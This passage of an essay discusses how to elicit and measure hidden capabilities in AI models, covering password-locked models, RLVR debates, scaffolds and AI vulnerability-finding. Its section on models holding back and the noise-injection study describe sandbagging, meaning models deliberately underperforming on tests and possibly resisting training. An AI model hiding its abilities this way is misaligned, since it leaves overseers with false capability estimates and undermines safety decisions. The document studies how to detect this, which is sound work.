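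Failure is also stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if the same methods bring out that ability in similar models known to have it, and if checks suggest the model was trying. The probabilities behind the answers help too. On a test of parity (odd or even), Gwern found that GPT-3 gave each of the two possible answers a probability of almost exactly 50%, however many examples the prompt contained. This is better evidence than a list of wrong answers because it shows no sign of a partial skill that a better prompt might strengthen, though it only covers prompts that ask for the answer immediately.

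The strongest evidence that a model doesn't have a capability, rather than just not showing it, is that the model lacks something the task requires. If a model can't tell apart two inputs that need different answers, it won't get both right unless the prompt helps it distinguish them.

### A hidden ability in a small image model

It is hard to know whether a new prompt has revealed an ability that a large language model already had. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied a case simple enough to check. They trained small diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step, to draw colored circles on request. The training images showed large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They tested whether a model could draw a small blue circle, a combination it had never seen.

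The team saved copies of each model during training and tested them with three methods. The first was an ordinary request. The second, which they call overprompting, asked for a stronger blue than usual. The third added or subtracted the part of the model's internal signal that represented a concept such as "blue".

With ordinary requests, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 steps, while others never did. Overprompting and the internal change worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps. So for about 2,000 steps, and indefinitely in some runs, a tester using ordinary requests would have reported that the model couldn't combine small and blue when it could.

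The special methods failed on copies of the model from before about 6,000 training steps, so whatever made them succeed later came from the model's training rather than from the methods alone. Park and colleagues also took the request-processing part of the fully trained model and put it into earlier copies. Ordinary requests then began to work at about the same point in training as the special methods did. This suggests that the model had learned to vary size and color separately by then, and spent the rest of its training learning to connect requests to that skill.

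The pattern held when the team removed the color word from half of the relevant training descriptions. Overprompting reached 100% after about 1,000 steps, while three of five runs still failed on ordinary requests after 2,000. A model trained on photographs of celebrities never learned to draw women in hats on request in two million steps, but changing its internal signal produced such pictures from about 500,000 steps.

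Park and colleagues propose that generative models acquire hidden abilities suddenly, before ordinary prompts reveal them. Their evidence for this general claim is thin, as they partly acknowledge. The experiment tested colors and sizes, which are much simpler than chemistry or programming, and the team knew exactly which ability to look for. It does show that a model can have a fully formed ability that ordinary prompts don't reveal. It also shows that when several different methods all fail, as they did before step 6,000, the ability can really be absent.

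Later work has found hidden abilities in language models by altering their internals, though in these cases the models were holding back. Mahran describes experiments by Tice and colleagues (2025), who added random noise to models' weights, which normally makes a model perform worse. When the models were told to underperform, the noise raised their scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because it disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the skill. But noise changes the weights, so strictly speaking the improved scores belong to a slightly different model.

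### Once in ten thousand attempts

Any definition is hardest to apply when a model succeeds very rarely. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's chance of success within a computing budget. If that chance is below a tiny value, ε, success counts as practically impossible. If it is above a higher value, δ, the model has the ability. Tasks in between are at the frontier of what the model is learning. But someone has to choose δ, which can be any number up to 1.

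A model that succeeds once in ten thousand attempts has no ability if the task is to guess a four-digit code, since blind guessing does equally well. But if the task is to write a 1,000-token proof, the same success rate is more than 10^4,000 times UNIFORM's chance of typing any particular proof of that length, so luck can't explain it.

Whether the proof-writing ability is useful depends on how much money or time each attempt takes and how easily someone can recognize a success. If an attempt costs ten cents and a program checks the proofs, a correct proof will cost about $1,000 on average, which is a bargain for an important theorem. If each attempt instead required a week of laboratory work, one success would take about 190 years on average. The right δ also depends on the harm involved. Harding and Sharadin note that a single situation in which a model produces hate speech may be enough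 to worry about.

A claim that a model can do something is therefore incomplete unless it states the elicitation method, how reliably the model succeeds with it, and what resources it requires. The full test description that Carro and colleagues recommend includes much of this. The resources should also include the work of finding the method, which may be large for the first person and almost nothing for everyone who copies it.

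The claim "GPT-3 could do math all along" fails this standard. It would be better to say that the original GPT-3 gets 44% of MultiArith problems right when given eight worked examples, which make the prompt longer and add a few lines of output per problem.

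## Drawing out an ability versus teaching it

With enough fine-tuning, a developer can give almost any large network almost any skill. A model never trained on Hungarian will translate it tolerably after fine-tuning on a few million translated sentences, but this does not show that it could translate Hungarian beforehand.

Fine-tuning is still one of the best ways to find abilities that prompts miss, but it can also teach a model new ones, so testers need some way to distinguish the two cases. Suppose someone fine-tunes Model M on 50,000 solved problems like those in its benchmark, and its score rises from 30 to 60. Testers can't tell from the score alone whether the training brought out a skill that M already had or taught it a new one.

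The difference matters for safety because drawing out a latent ability can take very little data and computing, so people with few resources may be able to do it (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*). Teaching a new ability takes more of both, and the amount needed is easier to predict.

Most attempts to distinguish drawing out an ability from teaching it look at how much the training added. If a model starts solving problems after training on five examples, it can't have learned the whole skill from them. The same is true if the model improves when the developer freezes nearly all its weights and trains only a few dozen, because a few dozen numbers can't store much. A more direct measure is how much information the model took from the training data. Testers can also check whether other skills improved. If training on algebra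 restores a model's ability to do geometry, that ability didn't come from the training data.

All of these are matters of degree. A model that plays chess well but has never seen castling might learn it from one example, which would be teaching, but only a small amount.

### Models with a password

To check whether fine-tuning finds hidden abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to get the good answers without the password. The model's score with the password measured how much ability there was to recover.

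For programming, the researchers had a model with 7 billion parameters imitate one with 1 billion. They did the same for competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions worked little better than four. MMLU took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a one-letter answer gives the model much less information than a page of code.

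Training a locked model on problems from one area of mathematics also restored its performance in the others. This usually worked even when each area had its own password, though results on MMLU varied by subject.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the solutions came from Llama 7B, a weaker model whose answers were often wrong, the locked model scored higher than Llama but well below its own score with the password, no matter how many solutions it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of an early evaluation of Claude 3, in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude.

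The team also tried reinforcement learning, which gave the model no solutions to copy, only a reward for each correct answer. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse on mathematics because the locked model was imitating a weak model that hardly ever got a problem right, so there was little to reward.

A skill hidden by a short round of fine-tuning may be unusually easy to recover. To test this, the team trained very small models with the password from the beginning. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples, which was still not many. The team had also trained the skill to a high standard before hiding it, so it may have been easier to recover than one a model picked up in passing.

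The experiment also measures only how often fine-tuning misses a skill the model has, not how often it teaches one the model lacked. To measure that, testers would have to give the same training to a model known to lack the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues did something close to this as a by-product when they trained the 1-billion-parameter model on the strong model's solutions to a tenth of the problems. It remained very bad at mathematics, so a few hundred to a thousand good solutions, far more than the locked models needed, were not enough to teach the skill to a model that small.

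### Counting parameters and bits

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, researchers trained only a limited number of randomly chosen parameters, froze the rest, and compared the result with fine-tuning the whole model. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pre-trained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

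In a model with 7 billion parameters, 100 parameters are one in 70 million. At 16 bits each, they hold 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of plain text. That is too little to teach a model mathematics, so most of the ability the model then showed must have been in the frozen weights. It's less clear what the 200 bytes did. Part of the gap on many tests comes from the model giving answers in the wrong form, and it could learn the right form from very little. "Up to half" also describes only the best cases.

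The number of trained parameters sets a limit on how much a model could have learned, but it may have learned much less. Donoway and colleagues propose a way to measure the amount itself. The model sees the training examples one at a time. Before it trains on each one, the researchers record its loss on the right answer, −log₂ p, which is a number of bits. They add up these losses and subtract what the same number of fresh examples would cost the finished model:

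excess description length = (sum of the losses during training) − n × (average loss on new examples afterwards),

where n is the number of training examples.

For example, two models could be trained on the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, so each answer takes 1 bit to encode. By the end, both give the right answer a probability of 99%, and each answer takes about 0.01 bits. One model reaches that level after two examples, so its excess description length is about 2 bits. The other improves steadily over all 100, so its excess description length is about 49 bits. The models have identical scores before and after training, but the second absorbed roughly 25 times as much information. If the answers were random, there would be nothing to learn, and the excess description length would stay near zero however long training went on.

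Just 2 bits could unlock a whole skill if the model already has it. Donoway and colleagues give the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all acceptable replies. A model that can produce all three needs only to be shown which kind the user wants, and one example may be enough. Teaching a new skill can take many more examples. If the skill requires 50 separate facts and each training example shows one of them at random, a model would need about 225 examples on average to see all 50, and it might do badly until it had seen nearly all of them.

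Donoway and colleagues say that these are toy cases. The measure also depends on the training method, and learning the answer format can inflate it early on, so they recommend scoring only the answers themselves. A related paper, *Bits That Count*, reports the same contrast in real language models. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large share of a model's best performance.

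### Does reinforcement learning teach reasoning?

Developers make reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers to problems in mathematics or programming. The model is given no worked solutions, only whether each attempt succeeded, so it is plausible that it could already do everything it does after training. But reinforcement learning has also produced new strategies in Go, where the feedback was likewise wins and losses.

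The central measure in this dispute is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, its pass@1 is 1%, its pass@16 is 15%, its pass@64 is 47% and its pass@256 is 92%. A model that seems unable to solve a problem when given one attempt may therefore solve it when given 256.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared several models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR on this measure, using tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models were clearly better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then passed them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version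 when both had 128 attempts per problem.

An example with invented numbers shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each problem in one half of a test 40% of the time and each problem in the other half 1% of the time. Training raises the success rate to 90% on the first half and lowers it to zero on the second.

| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 20.5% | 45% |
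| pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to anyone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve half the problems. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern during one of their own training runs. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. They also found that a base model could solve nearly all the competition problems that its trained version could.

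With this many attempts, some of the right answers could be lucky guesses. Every answer in the AIME, one of the competitions Yue and colleagues used, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would have a 23% chance of including the right one. They therefore read the base model's reasoning on problems it rarely got right. For 24 of 25 grade-school problems, at least one attempt had both correct reasoning and the correct answer. The same was true of five of six AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. These are small samples, but the result was the same for programming, where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by luck.

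They contrast RLVR with distillation, in which a developer trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested. We would expect this result from teaching, since the stronger model's solutions contain methods that the weaker one may never have used.

### Random rewards and no training at all

If RLVR mostly brings out abilities the model already has, the rewards may not need to carry much information. *Spurious Rewards* tested an extreme case by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, so a wrong answer was as likely to be rewarded as a right one. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards.

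Random rewards can't teach mathematics. *Spurious Rewards* argues that the training method's limit on how far each update can move the model tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often. This model often reasoned by writing code, and it was more accurate when it did. The share of its answers that used code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards, according to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

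The trick depended on the model. OLMo2-7B, from another developer, improved only with correct rewards. The Qwen models may have improved because they had seen the test problems in pre-training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames this contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces how spurious rewards can switch a model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports experiments on random rewards with training data that its researchers believe Qwen had not seen, so memorization may not fully explain the results. In either case, the random rewards taught Qwen no mathematics, but if it was recalling answers, they drew out its memory rather than an ability to reason.

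Karan and Du got similar gains without changing the weights. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), they sampled a base model's answers from a sharpened version of its own probabilities. For example, if one solution is twice as likely as another, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it 16 times as likely. Their program can't do this for every possible text at once, so it revises a draft solution instead. According to *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026), the program picks a point in the draft and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then accepts or rejects the new version according to the model's own probabilities, and no step checks whether the answer is right.

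The base model's single-attempt results were about as good as those of a leading reinforcement learning method, and sometimes better. Its weights stayed the same and it received no outside signal, so the ability can't be attributed to further training. Each answer did require extra computation. For the tasks tested, this is the clearest evidence that a base model can already do much of what RLVR gets it to do.

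### Problems the base model never solves

RLVR works poorly on problems the model rarely or never solves. In a common version, the model attempts each problem several times, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, the scores are all equal and the model learns nothing from that group. With eight attempts per group, about 8% of groups contain a success when the success rate is 1%, but fewer than 0.1% do when it is 0.01%.

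*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) confirms this in a controlled setting. A model learned a new action only after that action had succeeded in enough groups of attempts, and the researchers could calculate the required number before training began. The same mechanism can make a model stop solving problems it could solve before. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training may settle on a common wrong approach before the rare right one appears in any attempt, which makes the right one even rarer.

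But a developer can change the reward so that some failures score higher than others. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game about factories that sort robots. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in that form. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, which puts its average success rate below about 1 in 4,000.

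Ordinary RLVR made no progress, as expected. The team then gave partial credit for each check that a program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and stalled, with fewer than 1% of its attempts fully correct. They continued training from that point but went back to rewarding only fully correct programs. The success rate barely changed for around 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

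This is hard to describe as drawing out an ability the model already had, because the partial credit supplied information the model lacked, and the model went from practically never succeeding to practically always succeeding. In separate tests on programs that simulate bouncing balls, Sun and colleagues found that trained models could handle harder problems and new combinations of familiar ones, but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution. They also cite ProRL, in which Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer than usual and improved its performance on letter puzzles that the base model did badly on.

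Evidence that training gives AI agents new abilities is weaker than it looks. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained agent's best score in two attempts beat its base model's best score in sixteen, and takes this as evidence of new capabilities. But a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 85% chance of failing all sixteen attempts, so the base model may have been able to solve more problems than sixteen attempts revealed.

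Allowing more attempts doesn't settle whether a skill is new either. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's boundary as every problem it could solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, that definition puts nearly every problem within the boundary, even for UNIFORM, the random typist. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts are feasible. That is reasonable, but it means that whether a skill counts as new depends partly on how many attempts are allowed.

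Much of the work from 2026 supports Yue and colleagues on short training runs. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before RLVR and right after it. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. The team also examined a similar model and found that training had mostly strengthened its internal signals for layout, such as the start of a new step or the marks around an answer. When they added those signals to the untrained model by hand, its rate of correct answers in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%.

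That gain came mostly from better formatting, since accuracy changed much less when the graders ignored format. But after 2,000 more training steps, accuracy by this looser standard rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which Du and colleagues regard as a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise reports changes in a model's output but not in how it represents arithmetic errors internally. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.1 points higher after training when given one attempt per problem, but the base model scored higher when both were given 64. The paper describes this result as decisive, but the test had only 30 problems, so it is a small replication at best.

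*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) explains how both sides could be reading the same totals correctly. It tracks individual problems through training. Some problems that the model couldn't solve in 256 attempts became solvable, while others stopped being solvable, so the total could fall even as the model began solving new ones. When the researchers limited updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's.

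The source of the gains is clearest when researchers control what the model knows beforehand. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) invented arithmetic problems that used scrambled symbols for numbers. Some problems were easier to work forwards and others backwards. They taught one copy of a small model to work forwards, another to work backwards, and a third to pick either method at random. All three got about 80% of short problems right. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the single-method models leveled off at around 60% and 50%. The model with both methods passed 95%, because it had learned when to use each one.

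Krishnamurthy and colleagues never saw a new method appear. But a person who knows two methods and picks between them by tossing a coin still lacks the ability to choose well, and training supplied that ability. Whether to call this drawing out or teaching is partly a choice of words.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes that the general question is badly posed and proposes asking instead how often the base model already produces full solutions and whether it has the component skills. In its experiments, reinforcement learning helped only models that sometimes succeeded. When a model had the component skills but couldn't combine them, reinforcement learning produced large gains after some direct teaching in how to combine them. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) reaches the compatible view that rewards alone shift a model toward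 things it can already reach, and that new abilities come when developers add something else, such as search, interaction with an environment, or new information.

The RLVR models of 2025 owed most of their gains on standard mathematics tests to skills already in the base model. Manufactoria shows that reinforcement learning can also teach skills the base model lacks, if the developer designs training that leads up to them in steps. It is much less certain how much of a leading model's ability in late 2026 was already in its base model, because most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and far less training than the leading developers can afford.

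### When the test installs the skill

A tester who tries hard enough to draw out an ability can end up creating it. This is over-elicitation, and it can happen without any training. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply the capability. For example, a prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional, but it can't include a French–English dictionary if the test is whether the model knows French words.

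The equivalent with fine-tuning is to train on so many solved problems, or on problems so close to the test, that the model learns the answers during training. If the 50,000 examples taught Model M the skill, then the claim "M could already do this in March" is false, even though M scores 60 today. The test report should therefore include how many examples the testers used, where they came from and how closely they resembled the test. Testers can also give the same training to a model that clearly lacks the skill. If that model also reaches 60, M's score is little evidence that M had the skill before training.

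For a safety decision, though, it may not matter where the skill came from, because a person with a copy of the weights can fine-tune too. If 50,000 examples are easy to get, that person can have a model that scores 60. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accordingly recommends that testers put in about as much effort as a motivated attacker would. It concedes that some further improvement is always possible, so testing has no clear stopping point, and it leaves open how much effort is appropriate.

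The right amount also depends on the attacker's access. If M's weights are on a private server and users can only send it text, a result that needed heavy fine-tuning overstates what those users can do, though it would be a fair estimate of what someone with stolen weights could do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes estimating what attackers could do from another purpose of elicitation, which is finding out whether an input in ordinary use might trigger dangerous behavior that the tests didn't. For that purpose, a skill the model has only because the testers taught it is a false alarm.

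### When a model holds back

The hidden abilities described so far are ones that nobody had found the right way to ask for. A model may also perform below its ability on a test, either on purpose or because something in its training causes it to. Researchers call this sandbagging, after athletes who play badly now to gain an advantage later. Better prompts may not help much, since the model may already understand the task.

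Fine-tuning can help because training on good solutions pushes the model toward producing them, whatever the reason it wasn't doing so before. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which outlines how a developer might argue that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks, counts supervised fine-tuning as evidence that the model isn't hiding its abilities. It argues that a scheming model couldn't resist such training without a sudden and significant jump in capability.

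The password experiments give some support to this, since a handful of good examples usually unlocked the models. But those models followed a simple rule and weren't built to resist this. Fine-tuning also works best when people can supply good solutions. If a model's hidden ability is greater than that of anyone available to write the examples, it may learn only to match them. Reinforcement learning needs no examples, but the model must sometimes succeed, because the training works by strengthening what led to success.

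A jump in performance after a little fine-tuning is good evidence that the model already had an ability it wasn't showing. If there is no jump, the model may lack the ability, the examples may have been poor, or the training may have failed to draw the ability out.

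## Whether the capability belongs to the model or to the whole system

Model M's September score of 60 reflects both M and its new scaffold. M's developer would like to know how much each contributes. If most of the ability comes from M, other scaffolds will probably bring it out too, and the developer has good reason to restrict access to M. If most of it comes from the scaffold, people can get the same result by using the scaffold with another model, and restricting M achieves little.

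### What the added parts do

Some parts added to a model only remove an obstacle. A model may write the right commands and still fail because it has no working terminal to run them in. Adding a terminal fixes this without helping the model choose the commands. Other parts supply a missing skill, as a calculator does for a model that can set up a long multiplication but can't carry it out. Parts can also search for a correct answer by collecting thousands of the model's attempts and rejecting the wrong ones with a checker, so the model needs to be right only once.

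Swapping in a weaker model helps show whether a tool removed an obstacle or supplied the skill. If a terminal only removed an obstacle, the weaker model should still fail, because a terminal is little use to a model that can't write the commands. If a weaker model multiplies as well as a stronger one once both have a calculator, the calculator supplied the skill. The tester can confirm this by taking the calculator away and asking for the products directly.

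When the system works by search, the tester replaces the model's attempts with random ones and keeps the checker and the number of attempts the same. If the random attempts succeed about as often as the model's, as they would in guessing a four-digit code, the model has shown no skill. If only the model's attempts succeed, as with a long proof, the model must have narrowed the search enormously.

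### Project Naptime

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) presented a set of security tests from Meta, including some in which language models had to find and trigger flaws in short programs. The models did badly, and the team concluded that they had "a ways to go". Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought the test itself was part of the reason. The model was given a whole program and had to answer without writing down its reasoning or trying anything out.

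Their own system, Naptime, let the model reason at length, look up parts of the code, run Python scripts and watch the program run in a debugger. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's prompt with 20 attempts, so the effect of the extra attempts can be separated from the effect of the tools. These are the scores on one group of tests, called buffer overflow, where 1.00 is perfect:

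| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.20 in twenty attempts with Meta's prompt, all from half-marks for partial solutions. It scored 0.71 in a single attempt with Naptime, so most of the gain came from the tools and the room to reason. Naptime removed obstacles, but it also supplied a skill, since Python did exact arithmetic that the models often got wrong.

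In the swap test, GPT-3.5 Turbo got almost nothing from the same tools. Starting from GPT-3.5 Turbo with Meta's prompt, a better model alone adds 0.01, Naptime alone adds 0.03, and the two together add 0.70. Nearly all of the gain requires both, so it can't be divided into a share from the model and a share from the tools.

A weaker model that fails the swap test in someone else's scaffold may have an elicitation gap of its own, so the failure doesn't prove that it lacks the skill. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with Naptime and 20 attempts. It scored up to 0.72 after Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a flaw, an instruction missing from the original prompt.

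The gains were smaller on a second group of tests, called advanced memory corruption. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 with Naptime and 20 attempts, but only 0.55 after Glazunov and Brand removed an easy solution that the test's designers had not intended. With Meta's prompt and 20 attempts, it scored 0.32.

### Plain agents on InterCode-CTF

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 high-school-level hacking puzzles in which the solver must find hidden text called a flag. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported that its agents solved 95% of the puzzles, against 29%, 40% and 72% in earlier work. Those figures come from different models and partly different sets of puzzles, so the differences between them aren't elicitation gaps.

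The same paper has a better comparison, with GPT-4o throughout. In the benchmark's original scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 puzzles in one attempt and 43 in ten. In the new scaffold it wrote down a thought before each command and made a plan partway through, and it solved 79 in five attempts. (The 95% is 81 of 85, with a stronger model, o1-preview, writing the plan.)

Much of the improvement came from removing limits in the original scaffold. It cut each output to 500 characters, showed the model only its last five steps and stopped after ten actions, often when the model had found the flag but not yet submitted it. Removing these limits gave the model no information about how to solve a puzzle.

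Yet when the team replaced GPT-4o with the much smaller GPT-4o-mini, the system still solved 71 puzzles. The scaffold may account for this success, or the weaker model may have the ability too. The second explanation is more likely because the puzzles were easy and the scaffold contained little guidance on them, but o1-preview was still the planner in this test. Swapping in a model known to fail such puzzles would have been more informative.

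Memorization may also explain some of the successes. When the researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving the puzzles, it got nine right, although seven of those puzzles looked simple enough to solve in a step or two.

### Eight thousand programs per puzzle

ARC-AGI is a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, the first author of the password-lock study, described in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* a system that solved half of a sample of 100 public test puzzles.

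The system searched for programs that solved each puzzle. GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 Python programs per puzzle, and the system ran them on the example grids. It took the 12 most promising programs and had GPT-4o write about 3,000 corrected versions. It then submitted the most common answers among programs that got every example right.

Without the corrections, the system solved 37% of the puzzles. Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 percentage points, so Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% by sampling alone with the best prompt would have taken 100,000 programs per puzzle. Better prompts also reduced the number of programs needed, since matching the 37% with the earliest prompt would have taken about 43,000 instead of roughly 5,000.

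Greenblatt first presented the result as a record, comparing it with a previous best of 34%. Readers pointed out that the 34% came from a harder private set, and that the earlier system had scored 52% on the public set. Greenblatt agreed and corrected the post.

Readers also disagreed about what had solved the puzzles. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, describes methods like this as program search in which the language model suggests where to look. Others objected that a person had studied the benchmark and designed the method. Greenblatt had already argued in the original post that the same search over random programs would not work, so GPT-4o's guesses had to be fairly close to the right program.

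A rough calculation supports Greenblatt. Picking one program out of 8,000 supplies at most log₂ 8,000, or about 13 bits, of information. Specifying a particular 200-token program, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, takes about 3,100 bits. Many programs would solve any given puzzle, so the true requirement is lower, but most of the information needed to produce a correct program still had to come from GPT-4o, the prompt and the feedback during correction. Chollet's description is compatible with this. The search supplied only a little of the information, but without it GPT-4o would have solved far fewer puzzles.

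The checker here was fair because every puzzle comes with its own examples, which any solver may use. Many searches have no such checker. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI contest, notes that accuracy keeps rising with the logarithm of the computation used only if something outside the model can identify the right answer.

All three cases are now dated. ARC-AGI has harder successors. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) cites David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, whose agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 Slater's team had dismissed those benchmarks as useless. InterCode-CTF is still used to test small models that run on a user's own computer, as in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026).

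### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 people began to argue publicly about how much credit for a capability belongs to the model and how much to the system around it. Anthropic had limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. If cheap public models could do the same in a good scaffold, the restriction would accomplish little.

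Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, a company with its own system for finding flaws, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small or cheap models could largely find the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. AISLE took a 17-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the operating system FreeBSD, isolated the function that contained it, and gave that function, with some context, to eight such models. All eight found the flaw. On a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, only one model recovered the full explanation.

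Critics objected that AISLE had pointed the models at the right code. One commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the task to finding a needle next to two pieces of straw instead of in a haystack. AISLE also gave six of the models a repaired version of the FreeBSD function, three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. The eight successes show little without this false-alarm rate, because a model that calls nearly all code flawed will flag the real flaws too.

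The security company Semgrep tested the objection ten days after Anthropic's announcement. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the entire files that contained the two flaws. In 80 runs no model gave a complete and correct account, and only three runs named the right function as the main finding. When Semgrep supplied just the FreeBSD function, the three leading models recognized the problem every time. So the models' success in AISLE's test depended largely on AISLE having narrowed the search for them.

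AISLE responded by automating that part. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple program that has a cheap model write notes on each file, look for flaws in it, and then review its own findings several times. Given the whole FreeBSD file, five of the six models tested found the flaw in at least two of three runs, and the 18 runs on the repaired version produced only one false alarm. GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three runs, whereas in Semgrep's test it had got partway in two of eight runs on the same file. The two companies graded answers differently, but the improvement looks like a real effect of the scaffold.

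AISLE then ran the program on about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core code. All of its experiments that weekend cost less than $100. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. People with stronger AI assistants went through the top 30 to 40, and some were real and previously unreported. The program sends the model all the code, so the model never chooses where to look, and much of the final judgment came from the people and the stronger assistants. AISLE had also written the prompts for the kind of flaw it was looking for, and Fort expects the program to miss most of the flaws that AISLE's main system has found in the encryption software OpenSSL. AISLE reports no success with the OpenBSD flaw.

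Swapping the model had a large effect, by contrast, when the task was to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic gave two models 250 trials each in the same scaffold, starting from 50 known flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 trials and Opus 4.6 in two. Anthropic designed and ran the test itself and switched off some of the browser's defenses. But because the scaffold was the same, a difference that large must come mostly from the model.

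Each company had something to sell, and each was right about part of the work. A cheap model in a good system can spot some serious flaws. There is only weak evidence that it can replace Mythos Preview at finding subtle flaws, and hardly any that it can do so at building attacks. "Mythos-level hacking" covers all three tasks, so the capability as a whole can't be attributed to either the model or the system.

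### Ten thousand agents

The larger the system, the less we can learn about it by testing one copy of the model. For example, a developer might set 10,000 agents to work on an open problem in mathematics for four days, with a program that checks their proofs. If all of them ran the whole time, they would do more than a century of work in total.

To simplify, suppose that 10,000 agents work independently and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. A tester who runs only ten agents has a 0.1% chance of seeing a success and will almost certainly report that the model can't find the proof. Agents that share partial results may do better than agents working alone, since none of them has to find the whole proof.

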